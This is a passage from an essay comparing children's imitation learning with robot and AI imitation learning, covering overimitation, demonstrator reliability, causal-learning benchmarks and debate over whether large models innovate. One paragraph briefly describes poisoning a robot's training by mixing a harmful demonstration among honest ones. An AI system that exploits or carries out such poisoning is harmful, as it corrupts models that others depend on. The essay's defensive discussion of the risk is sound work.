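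These rules catch obvious waste. To find out whether a less obvious step mattered, a developer can change it and run the task again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends this for tracing failures because, on one benchmark, the best method for identifying the responsible step was right only about 14% of the time. Deleting the step is a poor test, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), because it puts the agent in a situation that would never normally arise. The paper instead has the agent make a new choice at that step and continue from there. It also warns that a step with almost no direct effect can still matter a great deal by changing what the agent does next. Repeating these runs would let an engineer estimate p for the copy-or-omit rule.

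### Where the likeness to overimitation holds

A child who taps a transparent box and an agent that rereads a file are both repeating a demonstrated step that the result did not require. In both cases, success does not show which step was unnecessary. The two cases stop being alike when something other than the action changes.

| What changes | Children | Plain behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Some successful demonstrations omit the step | Tend to leave it out, unless a teacher included it | Performs it about as often as the demonstrator did |
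| A gap separates the step from the result | Copy it less | Copies it |
| The demonstrator does it by accident | Copy it less | Copies it |
| The person who showed the step leaves, and one who used a quicker method stays | Often drop it | Copies it |

The children's responses in the table depend on intention, physical contact and the social setting. A cloned policy could respond to a physical gap or to who is present only if its demonstrations already varied with them, and even then it would be copying the demonstrator's choice of steps. Earlier training may help a policy filter out some unnecessary steps, as the differences between π0 and SmolVLA suggest. An engineer has to supply the rest of the filter through rules against repetition, masks on the training loss or quality scores like those used for π0.7.

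Causal confusion is a different kind of error from overimitation. A child who overimitates adds an unnecessary action but still gets the toy. The car has learned to take a necessary action in response to the wrong cue, so it hits the pedestrian. A child would make the same mistake as the car if she learned to lift the lid only when an adult's hand was already on it.

A filter that keeps only the steps that contribute to measured success can remove necessary steps whose benefits aren't measured. For example, if a cook washes her hands after touching raw chicken, the finished dish looks the same as it would if she hadn't. A robot that tested the step by leaving it out would find no difference and drop it, unless the engineer had included illness in the loss function.

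## Where the comparison with children misleads

If a child stopped washing her hands after touching raw chicken, a parent would probably soon correct her, but a robot would be corrected only if an engineer had arranged for someone to watch it and object. Differences like this affect goal inference, teaching and overimitation, so an engineer can make a bad design choice by relying on a finding that is true of children.

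### Lessons meant for someone else

A parent who shows a child how to open a box watches the child and repeats or explains whatever she misses. The people in most training data were not teaching when they were filmed, and none of them can see what the machine has misunderstood. This matters because children learn differently when the person they are watching can respond to them. *The social function of imitation in development* (Over, 2020) describes experiments in which two-year-olds copied the precise actions of a live adult more than those of an adult on video. In a stricter version, children copied an adult who could talk with them over closed-circuit television more than other children copied a recorded adult, so the screen alone can't explain the difference. The children who watched the recording may have learned less from it, or just cared less about copying it.

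The textbooks, recipes and how-to videos that large models learn from are lessons, but they are meant for people who already know certain things, so the machine is like a child who overhears an adult teaching someone else. Suppose a cooking video doesn't show anyone rinsing the rice, and the robot's initial estimate is a 50% chance that rinsing matters. If rinsing does matter, a video for beginners would show it 95% of the time and a video for experienced cooks 30% of the time. If it doesn't matter, neither would show it. With these invented numbers, the missing step lowers the probability that rinsing matters to 5% if the video was for beginners, but only to 41% if it was for experienced cooks. A robot that treats every lesson as one for beginners will drop steps that the teacher thought too obvious to mention.

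The difference is smallest when a person steers a robot to record training data, because that person knows the robot will learn from the recording.

### What infants know before the lesson

An infant who learns from one demonstration relies on prior knowledge. Inverse planning also needs prior knowledge, such as how holding a blanket closed limits what a person can do with her hands.

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, created a test of whether machines have the expectations about other agents that infants have by the end of their first year. It has five sets of tasks, which *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) lists:

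- Agents act efficiently unless there is evidence that they don't.
- An agent prefers the objects it has gone for before.
- Different agents can prefer different objects.
- Agents go for a goal they can reach over one they can't.
- Agents take intermediate steps to reach a goal.

The machine first watches eight trials that show how an agent behaves. It then watches a final trial and has to judge whether that trial is plausible compared with a matched alternative. In an implausible trial, for example, an agent that has gone for the same object every time might choose another.

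The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not reason like infants. The 2022 paper builds the expectations they lacked into a Bayesian model that describes each agent separately, which makes the model closely related to inverse planning. Both papers predate the large multimodal models of 2026, so their results can't show what current systems predict about other agents.

Newer benchmarks compare large models with children on other abilities. *BabyVision* (2026) tests early visual skills, such as tracking objects, with 388 questions and reports a substantial gap between people and the models available in January 2026. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models with children on a range of cognitive tasks. A model can fail a test of early vision and still predict people's actions well, because it was trained on many descriptions of what people do.

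Large models bring expectations to a demonstration, but they get them from text and images. Zandonati and colleagues relied on these expectations when they had a vision-language model propose what a demonstrator might intend. Before borrowing a finding about infants, an engineer can check whether the model has the expectation that the finding depends on, for instance by asking it how someone with full hands would switch on a lamp.

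### Copying in order to belong

Human culture depends on children copying faithfully, but some of this copying has little to do with the task, so it doesn't show that robots should copy every step too. In one experiment that Over describes, five-year-olds in Germany watched a video in which a group of moving shapes left one shape out. They then copied an adult's actions more closely than children who had watched a similar video without the exclusion. The video contained no information about the adult's task, so the children can't have copied more because they had a better idea of what each action did. A later study found the same effect in American children aged three to six.

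Children can also copy for strategic reasons. In a 1980 study, ten-year-olds copied a peer more when they expected to have to persuade that peer to eat unappetising cookies.

In the rule for copying or omitting a step, other people's disapproval was part of the loss L. To separate it out, let q be the chance that someone minds if the learner leaves the step out, and S the cost of their disapproval. The learner should then copy the step if

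pL + qS > c

where L now covers only the practical loss, and p and c are still the chance that the step matters and the cost of performing it. A child who feels left out has a higher S, so she may copy a step even when she knows that p is zero. Plain behaviour cloning has no S. It can reproduce steps that people perform in order to fit in, but the machine gains nothing by fitting in. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, make a similar point about social reasoning in general, which in humans is shaped by trust, reputation and the risk of ostracism. They suggest that AI may not need human-like social intelligence at all.

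An engineer can give a robot a motive to follow customs, though. If people rate the robot's behaviour and training rewards high ratings, the robot can learn to knock before entering a room even when knocking does nothing for the task. But it will learn only the customs its raters notice, whereas a child who wants to belong also looks for customs nobody has mentioned.

### Whom to believe

Natural pedagogy assumes that the teacher is competent and means well, which is usually true of a baby's parents. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) cites evidence that children first accept what people tell them and revise those beliefs only when other evidence directly contradicts them. A machine that learns from hundreds of strangers needs to be more careful, since some of them will be clumsy and a few may want to mislead it.

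One approach is to estimate each demonstrator's skill along with the reward function. In the Boltzmann model, a person who chooses between two routes takes the better one with probability P, where

ln(P / (1 − P)) = βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value between the routes. The learner can't separate Δ from β, a person's reliability, using only that person's choices, but it can compare the reliability of two people who want the same thing. If Ana takes the better route 95% of the time and Ben 73% of the time, the left side is 2.94 for Ana and 0.99 for Ben, so Ana's β is about three times Ben's, whatever Δ is. A policy cloned from equal numbers of their choices would take the better route 84% of the time, less often than Ana, while a learner that has estimated the reward can take it every time.

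The method can mistake a difference in circumstances for a lack of skill. Ben might take the longer route because he has a bad knee and the shorter one has stairs. The method also depends on most people being roughly right. If nine people in ten pick up a hot pan the wrong way, the one who does it correctly will look like the worst demonstrator. The table compares this method with three others.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
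|---|---|---|
| Estimate each person's skill from their choices | Several people with the same goal and similar costs | A mistake that most of them make |
| Keep only successful demonstrations | A reliable test of success | Inconsistent or wasteful successes |
| Have annotators rate each demonstration | Time, and annotators who know the task | Faults that the recording doesn't show |
| Check people on tasks with known answers | A set of known answers | People who behave differently on other tasks |

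Filtering demonstrations by success is easy but not enough, as Sun and colleagues' experiment with inconsistent demonstrations showed. Ratings can be used for more than filtering, since they let π0.7 learn from poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

Checking people against known answers is closest to what infants did when they favoured the adult whose delight had reliably signalled a toy. But a good record is weaker evidence of good intentions than of skill. Someone who wants to corrupt a robot's training can give twenty honest demonstrations and then a harmful one, and a learner that tracks only accuracy will trust the harmful one as much as the others.

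### Checking a lesson by trying it

A child who has learned to tap a box before opening it can try leaving out the tap, but a policy that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't. A post on Programmable Mutter, the newsletter of the political scientist Henry Farrell, makes this objection to language models, which can't explore to find out what causes what.

Psychologists often study causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects are on it. Sometimes one such object is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Yiu and colleagues report that four-year-olds who could play freely with a virtual detector worked out which blocks set it off. The researchers then described the children's tests in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and PaLM, and the models failed to infer the rule. Behaviour cloning and two reinforcement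 learning algorithms also did poorly, even after far more training than any child had.

Newer models do much better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and language models a similar machine and four objects. In the models' trials, two of the objects could affect the machine. Sometimes either one would start it, and sometimes it needed both. Participants chose their own tests, then had to name the right objects and the right rule. The table covers the adults who chose their own tests and four of the six models.

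| | Solved when either object was enough | Solved when both were needed | Tests used when both were needed (successful trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |

Samiei and colleagues stress that the models explored less efficiently than the six best adults, who needed only 8.5 tests on average when both objects were needed. But the researchers selected those adults for their success, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved a larger share of the harder trials than adults did overall. The claim in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) that the abilities behind human causal learning remain elusive for AI agents no longer holds for simple versions of this task. However, the paper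 also cites evidence that smaller language models are still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

The adults' results also show why acting might matter less to a machine than to a person. A second group of 102 adults watched a replay of the tests that the first group had chosen. When both objects were needed, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests, even though both groups saw the same evidence. People probably learn more from a test that answers a question they already have in mind. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded, perhaps because they took those results as answers to their own questions.

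A learner that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would draw the same conclusion no matter who chose the tests. Acting would help it only when the recordings lack the evidence it needs. Recordings of skilled people often lack it, because an expert who knows the tap is necessary never leaves it out. The disadvantage therefore comes from training on fixed recordings, and engineers can remove it by letting the robot experiment. But a robot can break things when it experiments, whereas an adult usually makes sure a toddler doesn't.

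### Bodies and hours of experience

An infant can use her own body as a rough guide to what an adult finds easy. A robot needs separate models of how much effort an action takes for the demonstrator and for itself. Suppose a person slides a heavy pan along the worktop to avoid lifting it. A strong robot arm could lift the pan easily. If the robot judges the person by its own abilities, the sliding will look deliberate, and it may conclude that pans must stay on the worktop. Even a robot that understands the goal may need different movements to reach it, so findings about when children copy the exact movement are a poor guide to when a robot should.

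Comparisons of data can mislead in the other direction. People often contrast the few examples a child needs with the enormous datasets behind a machine. But 20,000 hours of video is only about four and a half years of experience for a child who is awake for 12 hours a day. A preschooler who picks up a new action from one demonstration has had thousands of hours of practice with objects and people, much of it spent acting and seeing the results. The fair comparison is with a robot that has already had its general training, and some of these also need few new examples. (Large models also train on far more text than any child hears, so the hours of robot data are not the whole count.)

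Training a machine on data like a child's does not give it a child's abilities. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes a model trained on data meant to resemble an infant's experience, with language mainly from caregivers' speech. The model performed about as well as open models of similar size on tests like those it had trained for. It scored 41.1% on related tests outside that domain, and the researchers judged it far from infants' ability to generalise. Infants might generalise better because of what they know at the start, because they can act, or because of how they learn, but this comparison can't separate those explanations.

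### Whether large models only pass on what people know

To contrast children with machines, Yiu and colleagues distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Culture needs both. In their view, large language models are very good at imitation, but nothing in the models' training is designed to find out what is true. They also class behaviour cloning as imitation.

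They tested the idea with a task about tools. In the innovation part, for example, participants had to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is associated with the compass, but only the teapot would work. In the imitation part, they had to say which of these objects goes best with a compass.

| | Chose the associated object (imitation) | Chose the useful object (innovation) |
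|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The oldest model in the table did much worse than the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that the association with the ruler misled it. But GPT-4 scored close to the children. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that the gap between GPT-4 and the children was smaller than the gap between the children and the adults, yet nobody concluded from the larger gap that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems with four options each, so that models could not have seen the answers. GPT-4o scored 85% when told to consider each object separately, less than one percentage point below a group of 100 adults. Most of the adults said they had solved the problems by picturing the objects, so a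 body and eyes may help people with this task without being necessary for it.

Choosing from a list is also easier than inventing something. *Imitation by combination* cites studies in which children under seven readily copied an adult who made a tool but could not invent it themselves. San children in southern Africa, who have few manufactured toys and more need to invent their own, were also poor innovators, and adults do little better when the task is complex enough. The contrast between innovative children and imitative machines therefore exaggerated both how innovative children are and how imitative machines are.

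Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the idea that scaling up such models will turn them into intelligent agents, and expect them to be least accurate in situations that are rare or absent in their training data. But they accept that some future artificial system could seek the truth as people do. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, is blunter elsewhere and calls language models a new form of information retrieval. In July 2026, Gopnik still held that children can do things AI can't (*What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, The Humanist Review, 2026).

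The mathematics of late 2026 is a much harder test than the teapot. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's statement of "full confidence" in it. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, lists a second Millennium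 Prize Problem among the year's AI-assisted results.

Nobody could have retrieved this proof, because it did not already exist. Yiu and colleagues define innovation as going beyond the information already acquired. By that definition, the claim that large models are not innovators is now false.

Such results build on human ideas, but human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, and very little of their work would count as innovation if that disqualified a proof. Guillen (2026), also a mathematician, defends the cultural view in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* by discussing an earlier result about the equations of fluid flow by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Guillen takes as support for seeing language models as cultural technologies. He thinks mathematicians should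 greet a model's new ideas with communal pride.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. Yiu and colleagues argued that learning from text and images might not be enough, and developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A proof checker provides the test of truth that they said text lacks, since it rejects a wrong step however plausible it sounds. Checking also makes unreliable guesses useful, because if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Farrell and colleagues could therefore be right that models are less accurate on unfamiliar problems, even though models now solve some of them. A robot carrying hot soup has no such checker and can't safely fail thousands of times, so success in mathematics doesn't show that a cloned policy will work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

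The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* calls it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. A mathematical proof produced by a model can't refute that, because a system can produce new mathematics without wanting anything.

### Two uses of research on children

Engineers can use research on children as a source of algorithms, building a machine that learns as a child seems to, or as evidence about people, including the adults who will demonstrate tasks to the machine. The differences between children and machines matter mostly for the first use, because an adult who slows down for a learner, or leaves out what seems obvious, does so regardless of how the robot works.

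| Difference | Problem for borrowing a child's way of learning | What the research can still say about demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Most recordings are not lessons for the machine | How people change their actions when they teach |
| Starting knowledge | The machine may lack the expectations the method needs | What teachers assume a learner already knows |
| Motive | Faithful copying may bring the machine no benefit | Why demonstrations contain useless or customary steps |
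| Trust | Strangers' data need more checking than a parent's lesson | Less, since demonstrators' skill has to be measured directly |
| Testing | A policy trained on fixed recordings can't experiment | What teachers leave for learners to find out |
| Body and data | Movements and numbers of examples don't carry over | How people move when they expect a human-like learner |

Overimitation, the copying of useless steps, is a doubtful strategy for a robot, which unlike a child has no group to join. But the adults at Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger's useless steps about as often as the children did, so a cook's routine may include steps the cook copied from someone else and never understood. Those steps are likely to appear in the recordings a robot learns from.

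The same research can help predict how people will respond to a robot that copies them. Over describes experiments in which 18-month-olds were more likely to help an adult who had imitated them, and five- and six-year-olds were more likely to believe the factual claims of an adult who had copied their choices in a game. Adults also become more helpful after someone mimics their gestures. If the effect extends to robots, people could trust a robot that copies its teacher's movements more than its learning justifies. This is a guess, because the imitators in these experiments were people.

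Evidence about children also may not apply to adults who record training data for a living. Parents have years of practice with one child, while most of the adults who taught a robot in Cakmak and Lopes's experiment chose poor examples. Studies of adults teaching robots are the better guide where they exist.

The two uses also need different standards of evidence. Alon and colleagues observe that cognitive scientists treat a bias as a clue to how the mind works, while engineers treat it as an error to correct. An algorithm only has to work on the machine, so it can succeed even if the finding that inspired it was wrong. If the blanket explained the whole head-touch result, inverse planning would still work just as well in a robot. A claim about demonstrators, however, has to be true of them. If adults did not slow down for an attentive robot, a company that gave its robots moving eyes to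 get clearer demonstrations would have wasted its money.
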